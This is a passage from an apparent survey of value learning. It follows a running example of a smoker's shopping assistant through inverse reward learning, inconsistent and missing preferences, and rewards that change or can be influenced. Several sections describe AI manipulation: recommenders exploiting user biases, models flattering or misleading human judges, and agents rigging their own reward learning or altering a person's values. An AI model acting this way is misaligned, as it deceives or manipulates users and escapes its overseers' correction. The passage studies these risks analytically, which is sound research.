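Skalse and Abate are less optimistic about models that are roughly right. They argue that no realistic model will be free of error, because a complete account of how people turn preferences into actions would settle many of the main questions in cognitive science, artificial intelligence and related fields. They therefore study whether a small error in the model leads to only a small error in the inferred reward function. For each standard model, they derive necessary and sufficient conditions on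 how far real behaviour may depart from it before the inference fails. Some errors are harmless, such as a wrong value of β in the Boltzmann formula, but even a mild error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities can lead to a very large error in the inferred reward.

Suppose a cigarette gives Mara 11 units of pleasure but may keep her awake, and a sleepless night does her 100 units of harm. She believes the chance of this is 10 per cent, so smoking seems worth 11 − 10 = 1 to her, and with β = 1 she smokes on 73 per cent of evenings. The true chance is 12 per cent. The assistant knows this and how much a sleepless night harms her, but it wrongly assumes that she knows the true chance too. To explain her smoking, it has to put her pleasure at 13, since 13 − 12 = 1, so it keeps buying cigarettes. With her real pleasure of 11, smoking is worth −1, and she would be better off without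 it. Her error of two percentage points is enough to reverse the answer because the pleasure and the expected harm are nearly equal.

Chan and colleagues measured typical performance in a limited set of simulated environments, while Skalse and Abate's results describe the worst case, so the two are compatible. Neither shows how often real people's rewards are so finely balanced.

### People who are still finding out what they like

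All these methods treat the person's way of choosing as fixed. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption. Its example is someone who watches many genres of film before discovering that they like thrillers. The early choices are poor evidence of the person's taste, though they aren't mistakes in the usual sense.

One of their two models assumes only that the person's average regret per choice shrinks towards zero over time. Regret is the total reward of always taking the best action minus the total the person received. An observer can then do nearly as well as the person by predicting that the last action taken is the best one, but no method can guarantee a good estimate of how much better it is. If Mara tries gum, knitting and evening walks in place of cigarettes and settles on walks, the observer learns that walks suit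 her best. The observer can't tell by how much, because she would settle on walks whether they were slightly better or much better.

The second model assumes that the person keeps choosing with Boltzmann noise while their estimates of the rewards approach the truth. An observer that knows β and the sum of all the rewards can then also recover the size of each reward from how often the person has taken each action. These results are theorems and have not been tested on people, and some questions about the second model remain open.

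Both models assume that people eventually act on their real preferences, apart from noise. That is reasonable for films. But if someone has smoked for twenty years, the no-regret model implies that smoking is her real preference, so it assumes the answer to the question Mara's assistant is trying to resolve.

### Biases as a means of exploitation

A learner that knows Mara's weaknesses can also use them against her. Gorman and Armstrong illustrate the danger with a simulated system that recommends one video a day out of 1,000. Each video has five features that appeal to users' preferences, such as genre, and five that play on their irrationalities, such as cliffhangers. The chance that a user watches to the end is

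exp(−D² − E²)

Here D is the distance between the video and the user's preferences, and E is its distance from the user's weaknesses. The benefit to the user is 10 − 100 × D², compared with 0 for doing something else, so it depends only on how closely the video matches the user's preferences.

A user gains 5 from watching a video with D² = 0.05 and E² = 0.6, but the chance of watching it to the end is only 52 per cent. Another video, with D² = 0.15 and E² = 0.05, leaves the user worse off by 5 and has an 82 per cent chance. A system designed to get people to finish videos recommends the second.

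Averaged over 150 simulated users, a system that knew all of their preferences and weaknesses got them to finish about 77 per cent of videos and left them worse off by about 2.4 a day. A system that always chose the video the user would like best got them to finish only 46 per cent, but left them better off by about 3. Systems that aimed at completed videos and started with partial knowledge all moved towards the first result as they learned. The one that started with only the users' preferences did the least harm while learning, and the one that started with only their weaknesses exploited those from the beginning.

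The sizes of these effects depend on the formulas Gorman and Armstrong chose, so they are weak evidence about real recommender systems. Gorman and Armstrong recommend having an AI learn values directly, instead of learning biases first and deducing values from behaviour. This is hard to reconcile with the practical methods above, most of which can't infer a person's values without a model of their biases. In the simulation, the system that served its users best and the one that exploited them most both had full knowledge of the users and differed only in their goals. A value learner doesn't have the right goal until it has finished learning, and it may know what time of day Mara's resolve gives out well before then.

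## Preferences that conflict or are missing

Most methods for separating what a person wants from their mistakes assume that one consistent set of values underlies their behaviour. Mara may not have one. She may want different things in the evening and in the morning without being mistaken at either time, and on some questions she may have no view at all. A definition of her values has to specify what the learner should do in both cases. How much this matters depends on how inconsistent people are.

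### How inconsistent people are

In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), Amos Tversky tried to produce cycles, in which a person prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The first of his five gambles paid $5.00 with a probability of 7/24. Each later gamble paid 25 cents less with a probability 1/24 higher, so the last paid $4.00 with a probability of 11/24. Tversky showed the probabilities as shaded parts of a disc, which made neighbouring gambles look almost equally likely to pay. He expected people to ignore the small difference in odds between neighbouring gambles and choose the bigger prize, but to choose the better odds when they compared the first gamble with the last. After a preliminary session with 18 students, he selected eight who seemed inclined to choose this way and asked them about each pair 20 times. Most of the eight produced roughly the cycle he had predicted.

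He had picked those eight for their inconsistency, so the experiment doesn't show how common cycles are. A deeper problem, raised in *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011), is that a person may have a consistent ranking on every occasion, but not the same one each time. Any single ranking can agree with at most two of the statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A". If every answer comes from some consistent ranking, the rates of these three answers can't add up to more than 2. Rates of 0.6 each look like a cycle, but they add up to only 1.8, so changing rankings could explain them. Rates of 0.8 add up to 2.4, which is only possible with a real cycle. Regenwetter and colleagues reconsidered Tversky's data and data from more than 20 other studies, and found that many experiments designed to elicit intransitive choices had produced data compatible with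 transitive preferences.

That supports the transitivity axiom but doesn't help a value learner, because a person whose ranking changes from one question to the next has no single ranking to learn.

The answer can also depend on the form of the question. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, used pairs of gambles like these: a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1, or a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing $2. Many people would rather play the first, yet put a higher price on the second. In the first experiment, 127 of 173 participants put a higher price on the riskier gamble in every pair where they had chosen the safer one. A learner would rank the two gambles in opposite orders depending on whether it asked these people for prices or choices.

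More recent evidence on choices without risk is milder. In *How Do People Evaluate Non-Ideal Budgets?*, Amster, Akirav and colleagues (2025) asked Israelis how they would ideally divide a public budget, then had them choose between pairs of other budgets. In one poll, each participant compared the budgets in four groups of three. In the first group, each budget gave 80 per cent to one of three areas and 10 per cent to each of the others. The other three groups mixed these budgets with the participant's ideal, each in a different proportion.

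Of the 76 participants who passed the attention checks, 69 gave no cyclic answers in any of the four groups. Someone answering at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of groups, so only about 24 of 76 random participants would avoid cycles in all four. One participant who did give cyclic answers preferred a 25–50–25 split to 42–32–26, 42–32–26 to 25–32–43, and 25–32–43 to 25–50–25.

Only 26 of the 76 people kept the same order across all four groups. This is limited evidence of inconsistency, because the groups contained different budgets and no axiom requires people to rank mild versions of three options in the same order as extreme ones. But a learner that saw only the extreme comparisons and assumed the same order held in the other groups would have been wrong about at least one group for most of these people.

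Shopping records suggest far more inconsistency, but they are harder to interpret. In *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?*, Crawford and Pless (2026) checked the 2015 purchases of 1,664 Danish households for contradictory choices. For example, suppose coffee costs 1 and tea costs 2 on Monday, and a shopper buys one coffee and two teas for 5. On Tuesday the prices are reversed, and the shopper buys two coffees and one tea, again for 5. Each basket would have cost only 4 on the other day, so on both days the shopper chose the more expensive basket over the cheaper one. No stable utility function that always values having more can explain both choices.

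Crawford and Pless measured inconsistency by the share of its budget that a household would have to be wasting for its choices to make sense. The shopper in the example has an efficiency of 0.8, because 4 would have bought something at least as good as what the shopper bought for 5. The Danish households averaged 0.51. Two earlier studies that grouped purchases by month had found averages of 0.97 and 0.99. Crawford and Pless think the gap arises mainly because they had more opportunities to detect contradictions, with about 129 shopping days per household compared with 24 or 26 monthly observations.

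A figure as low as 0.51 calls for caution. A scanner records no price for a product on days when the household doesn't buy it, so about 98 per cent of the prices were missing. Crawford and Pless filled them in by drawing from the prices recorded for the same product on other days. They argue that the scores aren't an artefact of the data, because households whose shopper reported stress or money worries scored higher. This suggests the scores contain some information about the households, but it doesn't show that the typical household wastes half its budget. The average household also had about two members, and two consistent people who take turns choosing the groceries can look like one inconsistent shopper. Finally, every contradiction in the data could also be explained by a change in the household's preferences between purchases. Crawford and Pless acknowledge that it's impossible to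 distinguish this from error using purchases alone, and they measure waste because it can be calculated from prices and quantities.

### What a single reward function can represent

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) show in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, if there are no ties, one reward function can fit a set of comparisons if and only if the majority preferences contain no cycle. A function fits if it scores A above B whenever judges prefer A to B more than half the time. The size of the difference in scores doesn't matter.

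If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, no scores can fit these preferences, because A's score would have to be higher than itself. If there is no cycle, some option beats all the rest, so we can give it the highest score, remove it, and repeat with the remaining options. Liu and colleagues also show that any longer cycle contains a cycle of three, so it is enough to check the options three at a time.

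The arithmetic is meant for comparisons pooled from many people, each with a strict ranking, but it also applies to one person whose ranking varies with her mood. Suppose Mara compares the assistant's three possible orders in three equally common moods.

| Mood | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| After a hard day | Usual cigarettes | Half order | Patches only |
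| After an ordinary day | Half order | Patches only | Usual cigarettes |
| In the morning | Patches only | Usual cigarettes | Half order |

None of these rankings is strange. In the morning she wants to stop altogether, and thinks that if she is going to smoke anyway, cutting down only prolongs the misery. But over all three moods she prefers the usual cigarettes to the half order, the half order to patches, and patches to the usual cigarettes, each two times out of three. No reward function can represent these majorities. The three rates add up to 2, the most that consistent rankings allow.

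Two moods could not have produced this result. If one mood is more common, the majority preferences are that mood's ranking, and if both are equally common, every disagreement is a tie. Liu and colleagues prove that if at least three people draw their rankings at random, from any of a broad family of distributions, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially as the number of options grows. Mara's moods presumably agree about most products, which random rankings would not, so the theorem probably overstates the risk of cycles for one person.

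### Treating the conflict as noise

The most common repair is to fit a single utility function and treat whatever doesn't fit as error. In *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, written in 2022, Ou, Mayer and colleagues (2026) note that researchers often assume a reversed choice is a noisy observation without considering the person's perspective. If the assistant fits the Bradley–Terry model to Mara's cycle, all three orders get the same score by symmetry. The model then represents her as indifferent, although she has a strict ranking in every mood. It also discards the pattern in her answers, which would have shown the assistant that it needed to find out what kind of day she had had.

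This repair also depends on people making most of their errors when two options are nearly equal in value, as they do under the Boltzmann formula. Amster and colleagues tested a similar assumption in one poll, where they asked 84 people to choose between a random budget and another that lay directly between it and their ideal. Forty of them chose the closer budget every time. If the others had erred only when the two budgets were hard to tell apart, forgiving errors in close comparisons should have made most of them consistent. But forgiving every error in which the budgets differed by up to 20 per cent of the distance to the ideal made only ten more people fully consistent. The researchers concluded that a constant rate of error described the answers better. The test is indirect, because distance from the ideal is only a stand-in for how much worse a budget seemed to the participant.

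The type of error affects what a learner infers. Suppose Mara picks the wrong option one time in ten, whatever the options are. A learner that assumes β = 1 will infer a gap of about 2.2 between any two options she compares, whether the better one is slightly preferable or would change her life. Her morning answers, nine to one against the cigarette, are what this constant error rate would produce.

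### Keeping only the rankings that never change

*Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2009) proposes a way to rank options without deciding which choices are errors. It describes each choice by the options available and by "ancillary conditions", features of the situation, such as the time of day or the order of a menu, that may affect the choice but aren't part of what the person gets. It ranks x above y only if the person never chooses y when x is available, whatever the ancillary conditions.

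The resulting ranking can't contain a cycle, because if x ranked above y, y above z and z above x, a person offered all three could choose none of them. But the rule doesn't help Mara's assistant with its main question, because it discards any preference she has ever contradicted, however often or strongly she expressed it. She takes the cigarette on most evenings and turns it down on most mornings, so smoking and not smoking are unranked. They would be unranked even if the assistant considered only the mornings, since she chose the cigarette in one of the ten morning comparisons. The rule can still rank her usual cigarettes above the same cigarettes at double the price, assuming she never pays more than she has to.

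Bernheim and Rangel let an analyst exclude some choices when there is independent evidence that the person misunderstood the options. If Mara bought a pack of cigarettes because it was wrongly labeled nicotine-free, excluding that purchase seems reasonable. Excluding every choice she makes during a craving would rank not smoking above smoking, or nearly so. But it would require the normative assumption that a craving is a kind of misunderstanding, and the rule was supposed to avoid such assumptions.

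### Requiring several utility functions to agree

Missing preferences violate completeness, the first of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, 2004) shows that if a person satisfies the other axioms, a set of utility functions can represent their preferences. The person finds one lottery at least as good as another exactly when every function in the set gives it at least as high an expected utility. If some functions give the first lottery a higher expected utility and others give the second a higher one, the preference between them is missing.

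The scores that Mara's assistant used at the start can serve as an example if we add a coin toss between the first and third orders.

| Order | Score under Smoke | Score under Stop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The usual cigarettes | 10 | 0 |
| Half the cigarettes, plus nicotine patches | 7 | 6 |
| Patches only | 2 | 10 |
| A coin toss between the usual cigarettes and patches only | 6 | 5 |

In Dewey's design, Smoke and Stop were rival guesses about what Mara values, and with enough evidence the assistant would settle on one. Here both are part of the correct description of her, so further evidence doesn't remove either. Both functions rank the half order above the coin toss, and doubling every number under Stop wouldn't change that. The assistant therefore doesn't need to know how a unit of one compares with a unit of the other, which was a serious problem when it had to average them.

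The disadvantage is that the functions disagree about every pair among the first three orders, so the assistant needs a further rule to choose among them. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) discusses two rules for narrowing down the options. The first rejects an option only if another is better according to every function, so it keeps all three orders. The second keeps only options that are best according to at least one function, so it rejects the half order, which may be the compromise that Mara would find easiest to live with.

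Benavoli and colleagues argue that learners should model such gaps because forcing people to choose produces misleading data. They assume that someone who has to choose between incomparable options combines her utility functions with weights that vary from one occasion to the next. Suppose the weight Mara gives to Smoke averages 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.11. She picks the usual cigarettes over patches whenever that weight is above 10/18, or about 0.56, which is about 31 per cent of the time. To an observer, she seems to prefer patches but make a lot of mistakes. She always picks the half order over the coin toss, however, because the half order has the higher combined utility at any weight.

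A learner with a single utility function can't reproduce both facts. At the average weights, patches score 6 and the usual cigarettes 5, while the half order scores 6.5 and the coin toss 5.5. Both gaps are 1, so the Boltzmann formula predicts the same error rate for both comparisons, whatever β is. In the model of Benavoli and colleagues, the apparent noise is greatest where the person's values conflict. A learner could use the size of the noise to locate these conflicts.

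They connect this with a game in which an assistant can act at once, do nothing or defer to the person. If the person seems to make errors and the assistant has no uncertainty about her utility function, deferring is never its best option. A rational person who is forced to choose between options she can't compare may give answers that look erratic, and could therefore lose control of the assistant. If she can say that the options are incomparable, and the assistant represents her preferences with several utility functions, deferring to her is never worse than acting or doing nothing. Benavoli and colleagues call the usual way of collecting preference data "flawed from the start" because it doesn't allow this answer.

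The criticism of forced answers is convincing, though the result about deference assumes a simplified game and a particular account of how people make forced choices. Forcing answers is also widespread. Of the nine optimisation methods that Ou and colleagues listed, one could represent indifference and none could represent a missing preference.

Letting people answer "I can't compare these" creates another problem, because Mara might mean that the options are equally good, that she doesn't know enough about them, or that her values conflict. A small bonus can help distinguish the first case from the last. If the usual cigarettes and the patches are equally good, a free packet of gum with the cigarettes should make her prefer them. If her values conflict, a bonus that adds 0.1 to both scores for the cigarettes leaves the two functions still disagreeing about which option is better. Some philosophers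 take this insensitivity to a small bonus as a sign that the values are incommensurable, meaning that they have no common measure.

### Dropping the score

A learner can also use the comparisons directly, without scores. In Nash learning from human feedback, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced, a network estimates how often people prefer one response to another. Two language models then compete in a game to produce the response that people would prefer. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, here a policy that no rival policy beats more than half the time.

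In the cycle above, the equilibrium is to choose each of the three orders with probability one third. Against a rival that always buys the usual cigarettes, the assistant then ties a third of the time, wins two comparisons in three when it picks patches, and wins one in three when it picks the half order. Overall, it wins as often as it loses. Any fixed order would do worse against some rival. For example, if the assistant always bought the half order, it would lose two comparisons in three to a rival that always bought the usual cigarettes.

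A cycle doesn't always lead to random choice. Liu and colleagues give an example with four options, three of which form a cycle while the fourth beats each of them, with 53, 52 and 51 per cent of the vote. The equilibrium in this example is always to choose the fourth. They prove that, without ties, the equilibrium is a single fixed option exactly when some option beats every other by a majority.

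Liu and colleagues consider the random mixture an advantage because a language model that varies its responses doesn't suppress minority opinions. It is less attractive when all the opinions belong to one person. Mara would receive her favourite order a third of the time, and the order she received wouldn't depend on her mood. The method also ignores strength of preference, so the mixture would be the same even if she cared ten times as much in the morning as at any other time.

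When there are only two options, the game reduces to a majority vote over the data. Mara's pooled data contains 23 choices for smoking and 17 against, so the assistant would always buy cigarettes. Suppose the researcher had asked her on 20 mornings instead of ten, and she had answered in the same proportions. The count would then be 24 for and 26 against, and the assistant would never buy them, even though nothing about Mara had changed.

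### Is there a rational agent inside?

Many economists look for consistent preferences hidden behind inconsistent ones. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) criticise this approach in *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent*. They say it treats a human being as a rational agent trapped in a psychological shell that distorts its choices, so that stripping away the distortions would reveal the agent's true preferences. They object that this inner agent has no basis in psychology.

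Their argument uses a cafeteria customer who takes cake when it is at the front of the counter and fruit when the fruit is there. Even with all the relevant information, unlimited powers of reasoning and perfect self-control, he may feel more like eating cake when it is in front of him. He hasn't overlooked a fact or reasoned badly, so nothing shows which of his two preferences is distorted. Better reasoning doesn't have to make his preferences consistent across different displays.

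The objection doesn't apply to every correction. If Mara buys a pack because she misread the price, she has made an error by a standard that doesn't depend on what she values. The objection is much more damaging to the models of Evans and colleagues, which treat undiscounted values as the real ones and discounting as the mistake. An advocate of the inner agent could reply that Mara's morning preferences survive more reflection than her evening ones. That may well be true, but the advocate would have to show it for Mara, and would also be assuming that surviving reflection makes a preference hers.

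*The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models a person with two conflicting decision systems and an algorithm that learns only from their behaviour. A rational "system 2" decides whether to engage with an item, and an impulsive "system 1" decides for how long. The algorithm tries to maximise total engagement. In one example, a person wants calm music while working but is also a fan of a singer whose songs are distracting. Once one of the singer's songs comes on, they listen for much longer.

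Suppose the singer holds a listener's attention for 30 minutes at a time and calm music for 10. If the listener accepts every suggestion, the algorithm does better by always offering the singer. For calm music to become the better choice, the listener must accept the singer less than a third of the time, since 30 × 1/3 = 10. Each refusal means less enjoyment now but better suggestions later. Shirali proves that, in a simplified version with two kinds of item, refusing is worthwhile only for people who look far enough ahead. People who don't look that far ahead end up serving the algorithm's goal. People need much less foresight if they can send a signal that takes a little effort, such as an extra click to show that they don't want an item.

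If Mara's assistant judged orders by how many cigarettes she went on to smoke, she too would have to refuse packs she'd enjoy in order to teach it that she wants to stop. The people who find that hardest are those who most need the assistant to learn it. But Shirali's model settles the conflict in advance by defining a person's true interest as the reward that system 2 pursues. Shirali also allows the same person to have different interests in different sessions, so someone who wants calm music at work may want the singer at home. An assistant using this model would still need to know whether Mara's evening is a lapse or a session with different interests.

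### Why ask for consistency at all?

The best-known argument for consistency is the money pump. Suppose Mara has the patches but prefers the half order, so she pays a little to switch. She then pays to exchange the half order for the usual cigarettes, and pays again to get the patches back. She now has what she started with, but less money. With the moods in the table, a trader could take her money this way by calling on her after an ordinary day, after a hard day and then in the morning. Smokers can lose money this way without a trader, by buying a pack in the evening, throwing the rest away the next morning and buying another that night.

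One reply is that a person who sees where the trades are leading can refuse the first. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, answers with more elaborate sequences of offers designed to exploit even people who plan ahead. A more important limitation for value learning is that the money-pump argument doesn't determine which preference to give up. Mara could escape the pump by dropping any one of the three, and each choice would give the assistant a different order to buy.

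Money pumps are less of a threat to someone with missing preferences. Suppose Mara trades a box of patches for the usual cigarettes, which she finds neither better nor worse, and then trades those for a slightly smaller box of patches. Neither trade goes against her preferences, but she ends up worse off. In *There Are No Coherence Theorems*, Thornley (2023) points out that she can prevent this by never choosing an option that is worse than one she has already turned down. This policy requires her to remember what she gave up, but not to invent a preference between cigarettes and patches.

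The argument is also about the agent who makes the trades. An assistant can keep an accurate record of Mara's cycle without acting on each preference in turn, just as a doctor can record a patient's contradictory requests without carrying out all of them. So the argument is a better reason to make the assistant's policy consistent than to make its description of her preferences consistent.

Armstrong's case for a single utility function likewise concerns the machine. He accepts that human preferences are often contradictory or undefined, and wants to combine them into one function, using people's preferences about their own preferences to adjust the weights. One advantage is stability. A system with contradictory goals has reasons to revise them, because some of its actions undo others, and its designers may be unable to predict what its new goals will be. A system with a single utility function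 would normally expect any change to that function to lead to outcomes it now considers worse. Armstrong would therefore rather resolve the contradictions deliberately, before the system becomes powerful.

Stability is valuable only if the function is good, because mistakes in a stable function are harder to correct. Armstrong recognises part of this risk and warns against sacrificing real preferences to make the function more elegant. Stability also may not require a complete ranking. An agent that changes its goals only when the change scores higher on all of its utility functions would keep the gaps in its ranking unless closing them scored higher on every function.

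*Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) argues that an agent with missing preferences can have an incentive to fill them in. Suppose that placing no order is worth 4 to Mara under both Smoke and Stop, and that the assistant orders only when doing so scores higher under both functions. Next week the shop will have either the usual cigarettes or patches, with equal probability. Each product scores below 4 under one of the functions, so the assistant will buy nothing and score 4 under both. If it commits now to buying whatever is in stock, it can expect 6 under Smoke and 5 under Stop. Because the commitment scores higher under both functions, the assistant makes it, and from then on behaves as if it preferred either product to nothing.

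The trade-off the assistant has adopted depends partly on what the shop was likely to have. If there had been a 90 per cent chance that the shop had cigarettes, the same commitment would have been worth 9.2 under Smoke and only 1 under Stop, and the assistant would not have made it. Mara's values are the same in both cases, so an assistant that fills gaps this way may end up with a complete and stable ranking that depends on what happened to be in stock.

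## Values that change and that the learner can change

Mara may want something different next year, whatever the assistant does. She may lose interest in cigarettes or in quitting. If her present and future wishes conflict, the assistant has to decide which to follow. A separate problem is that the assistant's orders, questions and advice can affect what she wants, which gives it a way to make her easier to satisfy.

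### Whose evaluation counts

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the Markov decision process to cover both problems. Its model has one reward function for each "cognitive state" the person could be in. A cognitive state includes anything that affects the person's evaluations, such as preferences, beliefs and moods. The transition probabilities cover changes in both the person and the world, so the AI's actions can affect both. Each reward function can score any step, including steps the person takes in another cognitive state. Mara can therefore object now to cigarettes that she would later smoke without regret.

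Carroll and colleagues call a process normatively ambiguous if no policy is best under every reward function the person could come to have. Adding Mara's cognitive state to the description of the world doesn't remove the ambiguity, because the designer must still choose which version of Mara evaluates each step.

Suppose the assistant can give Mara one permanent treatment now, or none. One treatment removes her craving, and she stops smoking. Another removes her wish to stop, and she smokes happily. With no treatment, she stays as she is. The table shows how she would score a month of each life.

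| Mara's frame of mind | No treatment | Craving removed | Wish to stop removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As she is now | 0 | 6 | −4 |
| Without the craving | −2 | 5 | −6 |
| Without the wish to stop | 2 | −3 | 10 |

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, which differ in the scores they use. Over twelve months they give these results for Mara:

| Objective | How it judges the year | No treatment | Craving removed | Wish to stop removed |
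| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real-time reward | Each month by her frame of mind when it begins | 0 | 61 | 106 |
| Final reward | Every month by her frame of mind at the end | 0 | 60 | 120 |
| Initial reward | Every month by her frame of mind now | 0 | 72 | −48 |
| Natural shifts reward | Each month by the frame of mind she would have had without the assistant | 0 | 72 | −48 |
| Constrained real-time reward | As real-time reward, but the assistant may not alter how her mind develops | 0 | Forbidden | Forbidden |
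| Myopic reward | The current month only, by her current frame of mind | 0 | 6 | −4 |
| Privileged reward | Every month by a frame of mind the designer considers correct, here Mara without the craving | −24 | 60 | −72 |
| ParetoUD | Forbids anything worse than no treatment in any frame of mind, then picks an option that can't be improved for one without harming another | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |

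Real-time reward and final reward both favour removing Mara's wish to stop, although she now opposes this. Under real-time reward, her objection counts only in the first month, and she then scores each of the next eleven months at 10, for a total of −4 + 110 = 106. Over two months, removing the craving would have scored higher, by 11 to 6. Over three months the treatments tie, and over any longer period removing the wish wins. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a person with two possible reward functions and an irreversible change from one to the other. Over a long enough period, real-time reward favours the change if the long-run average reward after it is higher than any available without it.

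An agent maximizing final reward gives the objection no weight, so it would remove the wish even if only one month remained. Carroll and colleagues think the standard way of training language models on human comparisons resembles this objective, because people judge a response after reading it. A model can then score higher by flattering or misleading the judge. Real-time reward is closer to the objective of recommender systems that use reinforcement learning to increase engagement.

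These totals, like the averages of Smoke and Stop in Dewey's design, depend on how the scales compare. If we halve the scores that Mara gives without her wish to stop, removing the wish earns only 51 under real-time reward, and the assistant removes the craving instead.

An assistant using initial reward makes the choice Mara wants today, but it can lock her values in. If it had met her when she had no wish to stop and she later developed one, it would try to remove that wish, because it would still be using the old scores. It can also push someone into a life they will hate. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would be unhappy if he became one. An assistant using initial reward would make him a poet and keep him writing after he wanted to stop. An assistant using natural shifts reward follows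 the changes in his values that would have happened anyway, which reduces lock-in, but it would make the same mistake because he would have kept the ambition if left alone.

A myopic assistant avoids plans whose rewards come only after a person has changed, but it can still cause harm in a single step. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which users enjoy at first but which makes them lose faith in later recommendations. A system that considers only the next click will still recommend it.

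Constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD are safer but forbid too much. ParetoUD rejects the treatment for Mara's craving even though she wants it now and would be glad of it afterwards. It does so because, if Mara lost her wish to stop, she would score a year without the craving at −36 and a year without treatment at 24. That objection is enough to block the treatment, even though she would lose the wish only if the assistant gave her the other treatment.

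Privileged reward works if the designer chooses the right frame of mind, but the designer can't tell from the model which one is right. Carroll and colleagues show this with two stories that have the same numbers. In one, an AI can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. In the other, an AI trainer can nudge Diana off the sofa to exercise. Both people oppose the change now but would approve of it afterwards. Many people would want the AI to leave Bob alone and might want it to nudge Diana. No objective that uses only the numbers can produce both results, so the difference has to come from a normative assumption about which changes are legitimate.

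### When the learner steers its own evidence

The assistant in these examples already knows how Mara would score everything in every frame of mind. If it is still finding out, it can also influence what it learns. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, analyse agents that learn a reward function and pursue it at the same time. They describe a learning process as a rule that gives each reward function R a probability, given the agent's complete history h of actions and observations. The process is uninfluenceable if we can write this probability as

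P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h)

The sum runs over possible environments μ, each of which specifies how the world would respond to anything the agent did. The environment determines how probable each reward function is. The agent's history only provides evidence about which environment it is in, so asking a question can help the agent learn the goal but can't affect what the goal is.

A weaker condition is that the process be unriggable. This means that the probability-weighted average of the reward functions the agent might learn is the same whatever policy it follows, so the agent can't expect to push the result in its favour.

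Their example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the answer as final. Mara's assistant can do something similar. It asks her once, in the evening or in the morning, whether she wants cigarettes, and adopts her answer as its goal. It earns 10 if its goal is Smoke, which is easy to satisfy, and only 1 if its goal is Stop. What it can get away with depends on what it believes about her answers:

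- If it knows that she says yes in the evening and no in the morning, the process is riggable. The assistant asks in the evening and gets the easy goal.
- If it thinks each answer is equally likely to be yes or no, independently of the other, the process is unriggable. Asking at either time earns 5.5 on average. But the process isn't uninfluenceable, because if her two answers would differ, the goal depends on when the assistant asks.
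- If it knows that she gives the same answer at both times but not which answer, the process is uninfluenceable.

A riggable process can make the assistant act against both of its possible goals. Suppose asking in the evening annoys Mara, which lowers the reward by 1 under either goal. The assistant still asks then, because it gets a reward of 10 − 1 = 9, compared with 1 for asking in the morning. Yet asking in the evening is worse by 1 than asking in the morning, whether we judge by Smoke or by Stop. Armstrong and colleagues prove that every riggable process can lead to this kind of loss after a suitable relabelling of its reward functions.

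An agent may also choose not to learn. In one simulation, an agent can ask either parent whether it should be a banker or a doctor. It knows that both would say "doctor", but until it asks, it counts the two careers as equally likely to be right. The banker's reward function gives 10 for money, the doctor's gives 1 for a stethoscope, and each step subtracts 0.1. The agent takes the money without asking, expecting a reward of ½ × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9. Under the doctor's reward function it gets −0.1, when it could have had 0.9 by fetching the stethoscope.

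Unriggable learning keeps an agent from choosing actions that are sure to leave it worse off under every goal, but it doesn't prevent all manipulation. Armstrong and colleagues imagine an agent that will play chess as white or black, depending on a coin toss. Normally it is rewarded if its own side wins, but before the toss it can arrange to be rewarded if the other side wins instead. White and black are equally likely to be the rewarded side in either case, so the process is unriggable. The agent still makes the switch because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

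They also prove that any unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart that produces the same behaviour, given a large enough set of environments. But the counterpart's goals can be strange. If Mara's two answers are independent and both are yes, it would pursue 1.5 × Smoke − 0.5 × Stop. The theorem doesn't make the chess player's behaviour any more acceptable.

### What an uninfluenceable target costs

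Armstrong and colleagues describe a way to make any learning process uninfluenceable. Suppose people tell an agent to maximise whatever reward function someone writes and puts in an envelope an hour from now. The agent can write that reward function itself. It gains nothing by doing so if people instead tell it to maximise the reward function that someone would have written had they never switched the agent on. For Mara, the target could be the answer she would have given on an ordinary morning if she had never had the assistant.

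However, Armstrong and colleagues say that designers must settle much of an uninfluenceable learning process in advance, because one that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. The designers may also have to define terms such as "asking" and "parent" precisely, which raises the symbol-grounding problem. Mara's designers would have to choose between the morning answer and the evening one, and a mistake would be hard to correct later. In the simulations, the uninfluenceable agent relies on the mother's answer because its designers chose her as the standard.

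The target would also leave out changes that Mara has good reason to make. Suppose the assistant tells her about a treatment she had never heard of, and she decides to quit as a result. She might not have made that decision without the assistant, and in that case following her new wish would mean departing from the target.

The assistant can't gain by changing an uninfluenceable target, but it can still change Mara. If the target is for her to enjoy smoking without regret, for example, the assistant has a reason to remove her wish to stop.

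### Letting existing values decide

Sotala suggests accepting only those changes that the person approves of according to their existing values. He recognises that people will set different limits. Some may want help becoming more moral, while others may want to resolve their conflicts without nudging from an AI. In her present frame of mind, Mara scores losing her craving at 6 and losing her wish to stop at −4, so the assistant may offer to remove the craving but must leave the wish alone.

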